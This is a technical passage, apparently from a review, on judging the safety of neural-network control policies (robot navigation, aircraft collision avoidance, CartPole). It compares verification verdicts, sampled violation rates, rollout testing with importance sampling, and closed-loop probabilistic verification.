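
However, the attack was weak. It made one attempt per query, starting from the centre of the box and taking 40 steps of 0.01. If those steps are on the inputs' 0-to-1 scale, no input could move by more than 0.4, so the search could not reach either end of the target angle's range, 0.5 from the centre. The study didn't test uniform sampling, the method that usually produces a violation rate. If a policy breaks a rule on 1% of the box, 500 random inputs will reveal it more than 99% of the time. The study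 also didn't measure violation rates, so it's unclear how many of the 705 violations this attack missed covered enough of the box for sampling to catch.

The verifier has a clearer advantage on the loop properties. Turning on the spot never causes a collision, so violation rates on the collision rules can't show whether a policy gets stuck in a loop. Of the 28 policies that passed the collision rules, 26 failed a loop property. Choosing the policy with the lowest collision violation rate could easily have meant choosing one of those 26.

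A query that checks for a loop contains several copies of the network with linked inputs. Amir and colleagues made this possible by setting the angle between neighbouring lasers equal to the robot's turning angle. After a right turn, six of the seven readings are the old ones shifted by one place, and one is new. The target's distance stays the same and its angle changes by a known amount. Marabou searches for readings that make the first copy choose right and the second choose left. Two-decision queries usually took minutes, and 12-decision queries usually took hours.

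One could define a violation rate for the same loop. For the alternating turns, ten numbers fully describe the situation: eight laser readings and the target's angle and distance. To estimate the share of situations that trap the robot, one would draw these numbers at random, run the network twice for each draw, and count how often it turns right and then left. This works because the robot stays in place. Once it moves forward, its next readings depend on the shape of the room, so the calculation needs a model of the surroundings. Twelve identical turns in a row may also be too rare for random draws to find, even when a verifier can construct an example.

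### Verdict first, then rate

These results suggest ranking policies that satisfy every required property, including those that span several decisions, above all others. Path length or bravery can decide between them. The policies that fail are ranked by violation rate, lowest first, with each property compared separately so that a low average doesn't hide a high rate on the most important one. The next section examines whether this order puts the safer policy first. If no policy passes, the best-ranked one is still known to fail, but it is a candidate for more training or a guard.

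Sampling can also come before verification. One violating sample proves that a policy violates the property, so a developer can test each policy on 10,000 samples in a fraction of a second and send only the policies with no violations to the verifier. For a pool like the one in the navigation study, where 91% of the collision verdicts were "violated", this would probably remove most of the verifier queries.

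Verifying a single decision is often fast enough to be practical. In the navigation study, it usually took seconds. For ACAS Xu, *Reluplex* needed an average of 39 minutes for each φ2 violation, whereas *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describes a time limit of 116 seconds per property.

If the verifier times out on a policy, the policy has neither passed nor failed and needs its own category. If sampling found no violation either, the developer can report the upper bound on the violation rate from sampling and rank the policy below those proved safe. Corsi and colleagues did something similar in their 2024 analysis of adversarial inputs. They first used the approximate counter CountingProVe, then repeated the analysis with ProVe or Marabou whenever CountingProVe gave a rate below 1%.

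A verifier can also give a verdict on the violation rate itself. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) introduces a verifier called PV, which builds on the ProbabilityBounds method described in the previous section. PV takes a statement about probabilities, such as "the violation rate is at most 0.1%", and tightens its bounds until they prove or refute the statement. In theory it always finishes, except in edge cases such as a rate exactly equal to the limit. On a set of ACAS Xu robustness problems, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. A developer who has chosen a tolerance can therefore get a proof that a policy meets it, rather than an estimate with a margin of error.

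### The danger of a small number

The main objection to publishing violation rates is that people may mistake a small rate for an acceptable one. They may treat a rate of 0.05% as a pass, when they would find a verdict of "violated" hard to ignore.

The 2024 experiments by Corsi and colleagues support the objection. They trained agents to cross a grid, called Jumping World, without stepping into obstacles, and ran each for 500 episodes, or about 120,000 actions. None of the agents collided, but ProVe found violations on 0.05% to 0.09% of the inputs. When the team started the agents near those violating inputs, the collision rate rose to 1.1% to 2.1%.

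The same test on a simulated TurtleBot4 gave a larger jump in collision rate. Five PPO policies had violation rates of 0.8% to 2.8%. They collided in 1% to 2% of ordinary tests, but in 17% to 23% of tests started near their own violating inputs. The other four policies collided in only 1% to 3% of tests started near the first policy's violating inputs, so these starting points were not simply difficult for any robot. Each policy has its own weak spots, and a rate averaged over the whole precondition gives little information about what happens to a robot that comes near one.

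A non-zero violation rate can still be acceptable. The 35 violations of φ2 in *Reluplex* were later judged acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. A verdict can therefore make a problem look more serious than it is, and a small rate can make one look less serious. Whether a violation is tolerable depends on what happens after it and how often the system gets into that situation, and neither the verdict nor the rate includes this information.

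Tests near violating inputs recover some of the information a violation rate loses. They take little extra work because the search for violations has already produced the starting points. A developer should run them on the leading candidate before accepting its rate. In the TurtleBot4 tests, the policy with the lowest violation rate, 0.8%, collided 19% of the time when it started near its violating inputs.

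## Does a lower violation rate pick out the safer policy?

In published comparisons, a policy with a much lower violation rate is usually safer, but a difference of one or two percentage points is weak evidence. The main comparison is a table of six aircraft networks in the 2021 paper where Corsi and colleagues defined the rate by volume. Later comparisons of navigation policies are smaller and less direct.

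### The selection procedure

To select a policy by violation rate, a developer takes four steps.

1. Train policies from many random seeds and save several snapshots from the last part of each run.
2. Discard every policy whose reward or success rate falls below a threshold.
3. Estimate the violation rate of each remaining policy on each property.
4. Take the policy with the lowest rate, measure its rate again on fresh samples, and test it in simulation.

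In his thesis, Corsi describes a similar pipeline that uses a verifier's results at the third step. He compares it with a stopping rule, in which the developer pauses training whenever the reward is high enough, runs the verifier, and stops as soon as a policy passes. He found selection more useful because the stopping rule repeatedly interrupts training to run the verifier. These interruptions matter less with a sampled rate, which takes hundredths of a second to compute. But the stopping rule also accepts the first policy that is good enough, whereas selection compares all of them.

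The fourth step uses fresh samples because the lowest of many noisy estimates is usually below the true rate of the policy it belongs to. Suppose 780 policies all had a true rate of 5%. With 10,000 separate samples each, the standard error would be about 0.2 points, and the lowest estimate would typically be near 4.3% by chance alone.

The usual alternative is to choose by test runs. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains each method with ten seeds, picks one checkpoint per seed from periodic ten-episode evaluations, and then runs that checkpoint for 1,000 episodes. Ten episodes give little information about rare failures. A policy that fails in 5% of its episodes completes ten without a failure about 60% of the time. The violation rate can separate candidates that look identical after ten episodes, but this helps only if the policy with the lower rate is safer.

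### Six aircraft networks with equal reward

Corsi and colleagues tested this on HorizontalCAS, a public version of the ACAS collision avoidance system. Each network chooses between "clear of conflict" (no action needed) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The two properties are "if an intruder is close on the left, never turn left" and the same rule for the right.

From a large pool of networks with similar reward, they picked six with violation rates from about 50% down to 4.8%, the lowest they had found. They then estimated how often each network would cause a collision by comparing its choices with the correct actions in a dataset of safety-critical situations that comes with HorizontalCAS. They did not simulate any flights, so the "collision" column in their table is the rate of wrong choices in these situations.

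| Network | Violation rate on the two rules | "Collision" rate |
|---|---|---|
| acas_50 | about 50% | 14.21% |
| acas_40 | about 40% | 9.34% |
| acas_30 | about 30% | 8.22% |
| acas_20 | about 20% | 5.04% |
| acas_10 | about 10% | 3.71% |
| acas_05 | about 5% | 0.72% |
| acas_og, which satisfies the 15 standard ACAS properties | not reported | 0.56% |

The six networks rank in the same order in both columns, and the correlation is 0.98. If the violation rate were unrelated to wrong choices, the orders would match one time in 720. The six had equal reward, so a developer who looked only at reward would have had to pick one at random, with an average wrong-choice rate of 6.9%. Picking the network with the lowest violation rate gives 0.72%.

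The result isn't trivial, because the violation rate weighs every point of the precondition equally, while the dataset concentrates on critical encounters. But the two measures partly count the same mistakes. A network that turns left towards a close intruder on its left breaks the first rule and will usually also disagree with the dataset. Some correlation was therefore built in, and the table doesn't show how much correlation would remain for mistakes that the two rules don't cover, such as failing to turn when a turn is needed.

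A wrong choice also doesn't always lead to a collision, because the system gives new advice as an encounter develops and a later choice can correct an earlier one. Conversely, several slightly late choices can add up to an accident. The table supports the claim that networks with lower violation rates make fewer wrong decisions in dangerous situations. Whether they also have fewer accidents depends on how often a running policy gets into those situations, which the next section covers.

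The relationship may be less tidy than the choice of networks makes it look. Corsi and colleagues picked one network at each level of violation rate, about ten points apart, so the table doesn't show how much networks with the same violation rate differ from one another, which a developer choosing between close candidates needs to know.

A straight line through the six data points rises by about 0.27 points of wrong choices for each point of violation rate, and the networks scatter around it by about 1 point. If other networks scattered in the same way, the one of two networks with the lower violation rate would also make fewer wrong choices about 97% of the time when their rates are 10 points apart, but only about 64% of the time when they are 2 points apart. These percentages are rough guesses because they are based on only six data points, but the table is clearly much better evidence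 for large gaps than for small ones.

The seventh network, acas_og, satisfies all 15 standard ACAS properties and still makes wrong choices in 0.56% of the situations. Corsi and colleagues point out that acas_05 comes close to this with only two simple rules, which took little expert knowledge to write. They take this as a sign that broad behavioral rules are a good indicator of safety. The comparison uses only one network of each kind, and it isn't clear how many situations the two percentages are based on, so the gap of 0.16 points could be noise. The violation rate of acas_og on the two rules would have been a useful seventh data point, because Corsi and colleagues didn't choose that network for its violation rate.

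### Why the rate needs a performance filter

A policy can achieve a low violation rate without being any use. In each of the three tasks in the 2021 paper, a policy that ignores its inputs can score well:

- **Aircraft.** A network that always answers "clear of conflict" never turns towards an intruder. It has a violation rate of 0% on both rules and never helps to avoid a collision.
- **Navigation.** The three rules for the TurtleBot3 are to go straight when the target is ahead and the way is clear, never to turn left when an obstacle is close on the left, and never to turn right when one is close on the right. A robot that always goes straight satisfies all three and drives into the first wall it meets.
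- **Robot arm.** The arm has six joints, with one rule for each joint's left limit and one for its right limit. An arm that always turns its first joint to the left breaks one of the 12 rules completely and keeps the other 11, so its average safe rate is 92%.

These examples help explain how the safe rate changes during training. In the 2020 experiments by Corsi and colleagues, the safe rate started high and dropped late in training for both navigation and the robot arm. Their 2021 experiments showed the same pattern on both tasks, with different rules and a robot that had 11 laser readings instead of 19.

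The arithmetic above is enough to explain why the arm's safe rate starts high, since even a fixed action gives a safe rate of 92%. The safe rate then rises with the success rate to its best values, as the agents learn behavior that also works in new situations. Before the late drop, the safe rate becomes unstable, and policies with the same success rate have very different safe rates.

Without a performance filter, the snapshot with the lowest violation rate could be one that had learned nothing. Late in training, developers also need the violation rate, because success no longer distinguishes between the policies, and because the last snapshot, which developers often keep by default, comes from the phase when the safe rate is falling.

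The curves are averages over training runs, so they don't show how much a developer would gain by choosing the best snapshot from each run.

Corsi writes in his thesis that a violation rate of zero is not the objective for behavioral properties, because a dangerous decision can occasionally lead to a better outcome in the long term. For example, an aircraft might turn towards a close intruder to avoid something worse. A policy that never makes such decisions may have a lower violation rate but be less safe or less useful in practice.

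### The adversarial rate

Corsi and colleagues provide the most detailed later data in their 2024 paper. They map the violation rate region by region and call it the "adversarial rate". "Adversarial" refers to small changes to an input that make a network choose a bad action.

Their simpler task, Jumping World, suits this kind of map. The agent moves between cells of a grid, and its eight inputs are its position (with random noise), four sensors that detect obstacles in neighbouring cells, and the target's position. The noise covers exactly one cell, so each cell has its own rate. The rule is never to move towards a detected obstacle. Every move has a predictable result, so a policy with an adversarial rate of zero can't collide.

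They took five snapshots from each of five seeds, and published the results by seed.

| Seed | Success rate | Adversarial rate | Collision rate when started near violating inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.05% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 94% | 0.06% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.07% | 2.0% |
| 0 | 92% | 0.09% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 91% | 0.09% | 2.1% |

Ranking the five seeds from highest to lowest success rate gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest adversarial rate. A developer would have picked the same seed using either rate, so the adversarial rate adds nothing to the choice here. The paper states that it kept only models with a success rate of at least 95%, yet four of the five seeds in the table are below that. A strict 95% cutoff would have left only the seed with the highest success rate.

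The robot navigation results are a better test. The robot is a simulated TurtleBot4 with 15 laser readings, and every policy has a high success rate. The paper gives figures for five policies trained with PPO and four trained with TD3, an algorithm that learns the value of actions and suits continuous controls such as speed. The table lists them from the lowest adversarial rate to the highest.

| Algorithm | Adversarial rate | Success rate | Collision rate when started near violating inputs |
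|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.8% | 95% | 19% |
| PPO | 1.4% | 95% | 23% |
| PPO | 1.9% | 94% | 17% |
| PPO | 2.1% | 98% | 20% |
| PPO | 2.8% | 94% | 21% |
| TD3 | 1.0% | 96% | 12% |
| TD3 | 2.1% | 95% | 19% |
| TD3 | 4.5% | 98% | 26% |
| TD3 | 6.5% | 98% | 34% |

For the TD3 policies, the adversarial rate and the collision rate near violating inputs rise together. For the PPO policies, they are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.2. This is probably because the PPO policies differ by at most 2 points, while the TD3 policies span 5.5. That explanation fits the pattern in the aircraft table, but four policies in one group and five in the other are too few to confirm it.

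The last column isn't a complete measure of safety either, because it leaves out how often the robot gets near a violating input. In ordinary tests, all nine policies collided in 1% to 2% of runs, with standard deviations of up to 1.5 percentage points, so these tests don't show which is safest.

The TD3 policies also show that the filter's success threshold can determine which policy is chosen. The two policies with the highest success rate, 98%, have the two highest adversarial rates. A developer who required 98% success would choose the 4.5% policy, which collided in 26% of the tests near its violating inputs. With a threshold of 95%, the procedure picks the 1.0% policy, which collided in 12% of them. Its success rate is 96% instead of 98%, and the standard deviations of these rates are 1.7 and 0.7 points.

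A strict threshold on a noisy success rate can throw out the safer policy for no real gain. If a policy's true success rate is 95%, an estimate from 100 episodes has a standard error of about 2 points. The threshold should be low enough to keep policies whose success is statistically indistinguishable from the best, and high enough to remove those that have learned nothing.

### Choosing between snapshots of the same run

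Two snapshots from the same training run can differ as much as snapshots from separate runs. Corsi and colleagues trained five new Jumping World agents and mapped the inputs that led to violations during the last stretch of training. The agents performed similarly in ordinary tests throughout this period.

The published maps cover updates 440, 460, 480 and 500, with 64 cells each. The violation rate, averaged over the cells, fell by about half between updates 440 and 460, then rose to about nine tenths of its value at update 440 by update 500. The worst cell also moved, from the lower left of the map to the upper right. Update 460 had the lowest rate of the four, and a developer who kept only the final policy would have had nearly twice that rate.

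Sampling takes so little compute that a developer can measure every saved snapshot instead of assuming that neighbouring ones are alike. The result is also a reason not to use the violation rate as a stopping rule, since a rate that passes at one update may be much worse 20 updates later if training continues. However, the maps cover only the last 60 updates of training on a simple task. They don't show whether the lower rate at update 460 came with fewer collisions, because the agents hardly ever collided.

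The size of the network matters as well. The paper compares the four best-performing models at each of four sizes:

| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Jumping World | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 0.09% ± 0.04 | 1.69% ± 1.35 |
| 4 × 128 | 0.12% ± 0.01 | 2.14% ± 1.03 |
| 4 × 256 | 0.17% ± 0.03 | 2.52% ± 1.58 |
| 6 × 256 | 0.20% ± 0.03 | 4.59% ± 0.73 |

The average adversarial rate rises with network size in both tasks, and the authors suggest that small networks may be preferable for safety-critical uses. In navigation, however, the rates for the three smallest sizes overlap heavily, and only the largest size clearly differs. With only four models per size, the results support at most including some small networks among the candidates. The choice of activation function made no consistent difference. Swish had the lowest rate in Jumping World and the highest in navigation.

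### Comparisons between training methods

Other studies use the violation rate to compare ways of training rather than to choose one policy. *Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) trains a warehouse robot in three ways with the same number of steps. The end-to-end method trains in one difficult room from the start. The other two begin in an almost empty room and move on to harder ones. One, which the paper calls transfer of learning, freezes a layer of the network after each room so that later training can't overwrite it. The other, fine-tuning, lets all the layers keep changing.

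The paper reports violation rates averaged over five rules, such as "if there is an obstacle near to the left, go straight or turn right", for the five best models and three seeds of each method. It also reports collision rates in the training room and five rooms the robot had never seen.

| Method | Mean violation rate | Collision rate compared with end-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of learning | 6.86% | about 10 points lower |
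| Fine-tuning | 9.42% | about 1 point higher |
| End-to-end | 10.44% | – |

Transfer of learning has the lowest violation rate and clearly the lowest collision rate, with fewer collisions than end-to-end training in all six rooms. Fine-tuning has a violation rate one point lower than end-to-end training but a slightly higher collision rate. Both differences are small, and fine-tuning's collision rate ranges from 3 points lower than end-to-end's to 3 points higher, depending on the room. The violation rate was therefore enough to identify the best method, which led by at least 2.5 points, but not to separate the other two, which were about equally safe.

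Transfer of learning has the highest violation rate of the three methods on one of the five rules, which requires the robot to turn left when there are obstacles in front and to the right. A developer who cared most about that situation would have chosen a different method.

*Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) similarly compares four training algorithms with modified versions of each. It averages the violation percentage over regions collected during training rather than over one fixed box, so its percentages aren't comparable with the ones above.

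Studies that select individual policies have mostly used pass-or-fail verdicts. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (2023) checked 300 policies from each of two training methods for a robot that navigates a colon. Three policies trained with a safety constraint satisfied all four properties, and none of the policies trained with plain PPO did.

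The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues suggests using methods that measure and locate violating inputs, for example, to guide further training, build safeguards and estimate how much risk remains. Its examples don't include choosing between candidate policies, the purpose for which the rate was introduced. None of the later studies described here repeats the aircraft experiment with many policies at similar violation rates, so the strongest direct evidence for using the rate to select policies still comes from six networks chosen to have very different rates.

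## Does a violation rate predict how often a policy fails when it runs?

A violation rate alone does not predict how often a policy fails when it runs. The failure rate depends on how often the policy meets the inputs a rule covers, how often it breaks the rule on them, and how often a broken rule does damage. The violation rate estimates only how often the policy breaks the rule, and it treats every covered input as equally common. A policy with a 2% violation rate can therefore break its rule 26% of the times the rule applies, and do worse in use than a policy with a rate of 12.5%.

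### From a broken rule to a crash

For one rule and one step of a rollout, the chance of a failure is a product:

P(failure) = P(entry) × P(violation | entry) × P(harm | violation).

Entry means the current input satisfies the precondition, violation means the policy then breaks the rule, and harm means a collision or another unsafe event follows.

Suppose a robot has an obstacle close ahead on 5% of its steps, goes forward on 2% of those steps, and hits something after one in ten of those mistakes. Its chance of a collision is then 0.01% per step, or about 5% over a rollout of 500 steps if the steps are independent. In a crowded room, the same robot, with the same network and violation rate, might have an obstacle close ahead on half its steps. Its chance of a collision would then be 0.1% per step, and under the same assumption about 39% of rollouts would end in a collision.

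Unlike a rollout failure rate, the product also leaves out failures that no rule describes, such as hitting a table leg that the laser passes over.

### The claim that the rate is an upper bound

In 2020, Corsi and colleagues wrote that the violation rate is usually "an upper or lower bound" on the true probability of a violation, because some inputs in a precondition turn up more often than others. In their 2021 paper, Corsi and colleagues made the stronger claim that the rate is an upper bound on the actual probability of failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* repeats this claim. If it were true, a developer could take a rate of 2% to mean that the probability of failure is at most 2%.

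A violation rate doesn't always predict how often a policy fails when it runs, as policies A and B from the first section show. Both are subject to the rule "do not go forward" on a square of inputs, where d is the distance to the obstacle and g is how directly the goal lies ahead. Suppose half of a robot's visits to this square are spread uniformly over the corner where d is at most 0.2 and g is at least 0.8, so the obstacle is very near and the goal is almost straight behind it. The other half are spread uniformly over the whole square.

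| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 12.5% | 2% |
| Violations among the corner half of the visits | 0% | 50% |
| Violations among the uniform half of the visits | 12.5% | 2% |
| Violations among all visits | 6.25% | 26% |

Policy A goes forward only when d + g is above 1.5, so it never does in the corner, where d + g is at most 1.2. Policy B's violating triangle lies inside the corner and fills half of it. B therefore breaks the rule about four times as often as A, although its violation rate is less than a sixth of A's.

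The reversal can also happen when visits are less lopsided than these. If a share c of the visits falls in the corner and the rest are uniform over the square, A breaks the rule on 0.125(1 − c) of its visits and B on 0.5c + 0.02(1 − c). These rates are equal when c is about 17%. The corner then receives about 21% of all visits, because some of the uniform visits also land there. Since the corner covers 4% of the square, B becomes the worse policy once the robot goes there a little over five times as often as it would if all visits were uniform.

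### The bound that does hold

Let w(x) be the density ratio at input x, meaning how many times more often the policy visits the neighbourhood of x than it would if its visits were uniform over the precondition X. Adding up the visits over the violating part X_bad gives

P(violation | entry) = (1/|X|) ∫ w(x) dx over X_bad = (average w on X_bad) × violation rate.

The average of w on the violating part can't exceed the largest value of w anywhere, so

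P(violation | entry) ≤ (largest w) × violation rate.

In the example, the corner receives 52% of the visits, which is the half concentrated there plus 4% of the other half. It fills 4% of the square, so w is 0.52/0.04 = 13 there. The rest of the square receives 48% of the visits on 96% of the area, so w is 0.5. For policy B, the bound is 13 × 2% = 26%, which is exactly its violation probability. For policy A, the bound is 13 × 12.5%, which is more than 100% and so doesn't limit the violation probability.

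The first formula also shows when the 2021 claim is right. The rate is an upper bound on P(violation | entry) exactly when the average w on the violating part is at most 1, meaning the policy visits that part no more often than uniform sampling would. This holds for policy A, whose average is 0.5. The condition depends on the policy's visits as well as the network, so verifying the network alone can't establish it.

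If every ratio w lies between 0.5 and 13 for both policies, the policy with the lower violation rate is certain to have fewer violations per visit only when the rates differ by more than a factor of 26. A's rate is 6.25 times B's, so these bounds don't guarantee that B has fewer violations per visit.

The largest w can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose a network has 13 inputs and the policy's visits are spread uniformly over the middle half of each input's range. Then w is 2^13 = 8,192 everywhere the policy visits. To guarantee violations on at most 1% of visits, the violation rate would have to be below about 0.00012%. By the 3/n bound, showing this takes about 2.5 million samples with no violations.

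When the violation rate is tiny, though, the bound covers many environments, whereas a rollout failure rate describes only the environment where the developer measured it. For example, a policy with a violation rate of 0.01% breaks its rule on at most 1% of its visits in any building where w stays below 100.

A developer who can specify the visit distribution doesn't need the bound. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute a guaranteed range for the probability that a network satisfies a constraint when its inputs follow a given distribution. Their method samples near the border between safe and unsafe inputs and uses regression trees to divide the input space there. For a running policy, the distribution is hard to get. Usually the developer has only a log of past visits, and a log from one building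 may not describe visits in another.

### What the CartPole comparison supports

Corsi and colleagues supported the 2021 paper's upper-bound claim with a comparison on CartPole. They plotted the inputs that a policy met most often over 10,000 episodes beside the inputs on which ProVe had found violations of a safety property. The policy rarely visited the regions where the violations lay.

The two CartPole rules in the 2020 paper suggest why. They apply when the pole already leans well to one side and may be swinging further that way, and they require the policy to prefer pushing the cart towards that side. A good policy keeps the pole near upright, so it seldom meets these inputs. The plots may therefore show mainly that the rules rarely apply. If a rule applied on 0.1% of the policy's steps and the policy broke it on half of those, violations would occur on only 0.05% of steps and the plots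 would look much the same.

The violation rate will often still be higher than the probability of a violation per step of ordinary running, which is P(entry) × P(violation | entry). For policy B, whose violation rate is 2%, this is true if the robot is in the precondition on fewer than about 7.7% of its steps. But the chance of at least one violation grows over an episode. If a policy makes 50 independent decisions inside a precondition, each with a 2% chance of a violation, it has a 64% chance of breaking the rule at least once.

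The comparison suggests that these violations would hardly matter in this simulator. If none of the 10,000 episodes had reached a violating input, the share of episodes that do would be below 0.03% with 95% confidence. The paper reports only that such inputs were rarely encountered and gives no count, so this bound may not apply. Still, 10,000 simulated episodes may miss mistakes that a search of the input space finds, and a knock to the cart or a noisy sensor could lead the policy to them. Neither point makes the violation rate an upper bound on how often a policy fails for other policies and tasks.

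There is some reason to expect the CartPole pattern elsewhere. Training corrects a policy mostly on the inputs it encounters, so mistakes should last longest on inputs it rarely encounters. The Jumping World agents fit this pattern. At their violation rates, 120,000 actions spread evenly over the inputs would have produced roughly 60 to 110 violations per agent, but none of the agents collided.

Reward can also lead a policy into states where it makes mistakes. In the 2020 navigation experiment, the network learned late in training to take shorter paths close to obstacles. This increases visits to the precondition while the safe rate falls.

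### Inputs that cannot occur

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* makes a second comparison of this kind, using 1,000 episodes of the policy trained with safety rules. It plots the height of the surgical instrument's tip against its distance from the target. Most violations were at low heights and large distances, while the states the policy visited lay roughly along a straight line. The paper concludes that the policy rarely meets violating inputs, but warns that these rare cases could still be fatal.

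The network's inputs help to explain the gap between the two plots. Apart from whether the gripper is open, the network receives three coordinates for the tip, three for the target, and the distance between them. The six coordinates determine the distance, so in a box where all seven numbers vary independently, the robot can never receive almost every input. The possible inputs form a six-dimensional surface with zero volume, so w is infinite on it and the density-ratio bound gives no information. Violations close to the surface still matter because sensor noise could produce them, but a violation rate also counts those far from it.

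*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* measures how much this matters for policies with memory. Such a policy has a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes its past observations. Many combinations of these numbers can't arise from any real history. The method, RNN-ProVe, records the hidden states that occur during training and trains a classifier to recognize feasible ones. It then draws hidden states uniformly, keeps the 11% to 13% that the classifier accepts, and counts violations among those.

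| Navigation task | Violations, all hidden states | Violations, feasible hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | 23.87% | 1.42% |
| 8 × 8 grid | 21.24% | 13.37% |
| 16 × 16 grid | 4.94% | 0.79% |

On the smallest grid, an exact count over the feasible hidden states gave 1.44%, so the filtered estimate is accurate there and the uniform one is about 17 times too high. The size of this error varies between grids. Uniform sampling gives the 4 × 4 policies the highest violation rate, while the filtered estimates give the 8 × 8 policies a much higher rate than the 4 × 4 ones. These are averages over ten policies on different tasks, so there is no need to rank them against each other, but the same distortion could affect candidate policies for the same task.

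The filter removes impossible inputs but gives the remaining ones equal weight, so the resulting violation rate is still not the probability of a violation when the policy runs. The filter also currently requires discrete states and observations.

### Each policy has its own visit distribution

The calculation for policies A and B used the same visits for both, but a policy's actions determine which states it reaches next. Marzari and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that a policy can be robust at every single step and still become unsafe as small errors accumulate over a long run.

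Policy A goes forward only where d is above 0.5, because g can't exceed 1. Each step forward brings the obstacle closer, so after a few violations d + g drops below 1.5 and A turns away. If the obstacle stands still and each step covers less than half the danger zone, A's violations never end in contact, so P(harm | violation) is zero.

In the danger zone, policy B goes forward only where d is below 0.2 and turns away everywhere else. Going forward makes d smaller, so if the goal stays ahead, B keeps going until it hits the obstacle, and P(harm | violation) is close to 1. But B gets that close to an obstacle only if something puts it there, such as a person stepping in front of it or a turn that brings a nearby wall into its path. It may therefore crash often in a busy corridor but never in an empty hall.

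By logging every input, the action taken and what followed in one set of rollouts, a developer can measure the share of steps inside the precondition, the share of those steps with a violation, and the share of violations that led to harm. If two policies have similar failure rates but one enters the precondition far more often, that policy will probably be more sensitive to a change of building.

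### Rollouts and rare failures

Rollouts test a policy in the states it visits, count real harm, and catch failures that nobody wrote a rule for, but they can miss rare failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, before the violation rate existed. They trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, for about 300,000 episodes each. The median humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing it fall even once, an evaluator would need to run more episodes than the training used.

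They then compared 50 humanoid policies saved at different points in training. By the end of the evaluation, 36 of them had never failed in ordinary rollouts, so the results couldn't rank those 36. A violation rate might have ranked them, but it requires a rule about single decisions, and it isn't obvious what that rule would be for a humanoid that must not fall over.

Uesato and colleagues addressed this with importance sampling, which tests the policy more often in situations where it is likely to fail and then corrects for the extra tests. If p(x) is how often a starting condition x occurs in ordinary use and q(x) is how often the tester chooses it, each failure from x counts as p(x)/q(x) failures. If the tester chooses x 20 times as often as it occurs in ordinary use, each failure from x counts as a twentieth of a failure. This weight is a density ratio, like w above.

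The best choice of q is proportional to p(x) times the square root of the failure probability at x. To estimate that probability, they trained a second network to predict failures from a starting condition. The final policy fails too rarely to provide training data, so they used data from earlier versions, which fail more often.

The number of episodes needed to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three, 95% of the time, fell from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid and from 11,000 to 750 for a simulated racing car that must not hit the wall. The policy that the method picked from the 50 policies was more than three times as robust as the one picked using plain rollouts.

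The method relies on the final policy failing in roughly the same situations as its earlier versions. If the final policy has a new kind of failure that the predictor gives a low probability, a limited number of tests will usually underestimate the risk. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running ordinary rollouts, which at worst doubles the amount of testing compared with ordinary rollouts alone.

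Rare failures are also hard to measure on physical robots. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) evaluates a policy for the Go2, a four-legged robot, that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 rollouts. Estimating that rate to within about 10% would take 100 failures, or some 280,000 rollouts. At that failure rate, a test of 50 rollouts on the real robot would contain no failures 98% of the time.

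The paper also uses importance sampling. When it alters the conditions at every step of a rollout, it multiplies the corrections together. If each correction lies between ½ and 2, the product over 20 steps can range from about one millionth to about a million, and a few rollouts may dominate the estimate. Altering only the starting state avoids multiplying corrections across steps.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) takes that simpler route to certify, with high confidence, an upper bound on the failure probability over a set of starting states. Its method first explores the set to find the failure-prone part, then mixes draws from that part with draws from the ordinary distribution. The mixture limits the correction weights, so if half the draws are ordinary, no failure gets a weight above two.

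### Checking the policy together with its environment

Closed-loop verification analyses the policy and its environment as one system, so it doesn't need a precondition or a guess about which states the policy will visit. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define P_k(s) as the probability of reaching a failure state within k steps from state s. P_k(s) is 1 if s is a failure state and 0 if s is safe and k = 0. Otherwise, it is the average of P_(k−1) over the possible next states.

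Because there are infinitely many starting states, their algorithm, MOSAIC, works with boxes of states:

1. Divide the starting states into boxes, and split each box until the policy takes the same action everywhere in each piece.
2. Use a formula for the environment to compute a new box that contains every state that the action could lead to.
3. Repeat for k steps, and treat any box that touches a failure state as a failure.
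4. Compute the highest failure probability in the resulting finite model.

The result is an upper bound on P_k for every state in each starting box. The bound accounts for entry, violation, harm and random faults. In the experiments, each action had a 0.2 probability of running twice by mistake.

Computing such a bound takes so long that it is practical only for short horizons and few inputs. Bacci and Parker bounded the failure probability over seven steps, which took about 50 minutes for a swinging pendulum (two inputs) and about 30 minutes for CartPole (four inputs). Both policies had been trained in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. For part of the pendulum's starting region, the bound was exactly zero, which no number of rollouts could have proved.

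The bounds can also be very loose. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to policies that choose actions at random and tried several ways of grouping the states.

| Task | Steps | Loosest bound on failure | Tightest bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, larger starting region | 20 | 63% (30 min) | 0% (33 min) |
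| Adaptive cruise control | 7 | 62% (29 min) | 3.1% (152 min) |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | 5.7% (71 min) | 5.7% (69 min) |

The ball's policy can't fail within 20 steps, yet one analysis gives an upper bound of 63% on its failure probability. Ranking policies by such bounds could therefore favour a policy that is easier to analyse over one that fails less often. The bounds also apply to the worst starting state, not the average one.

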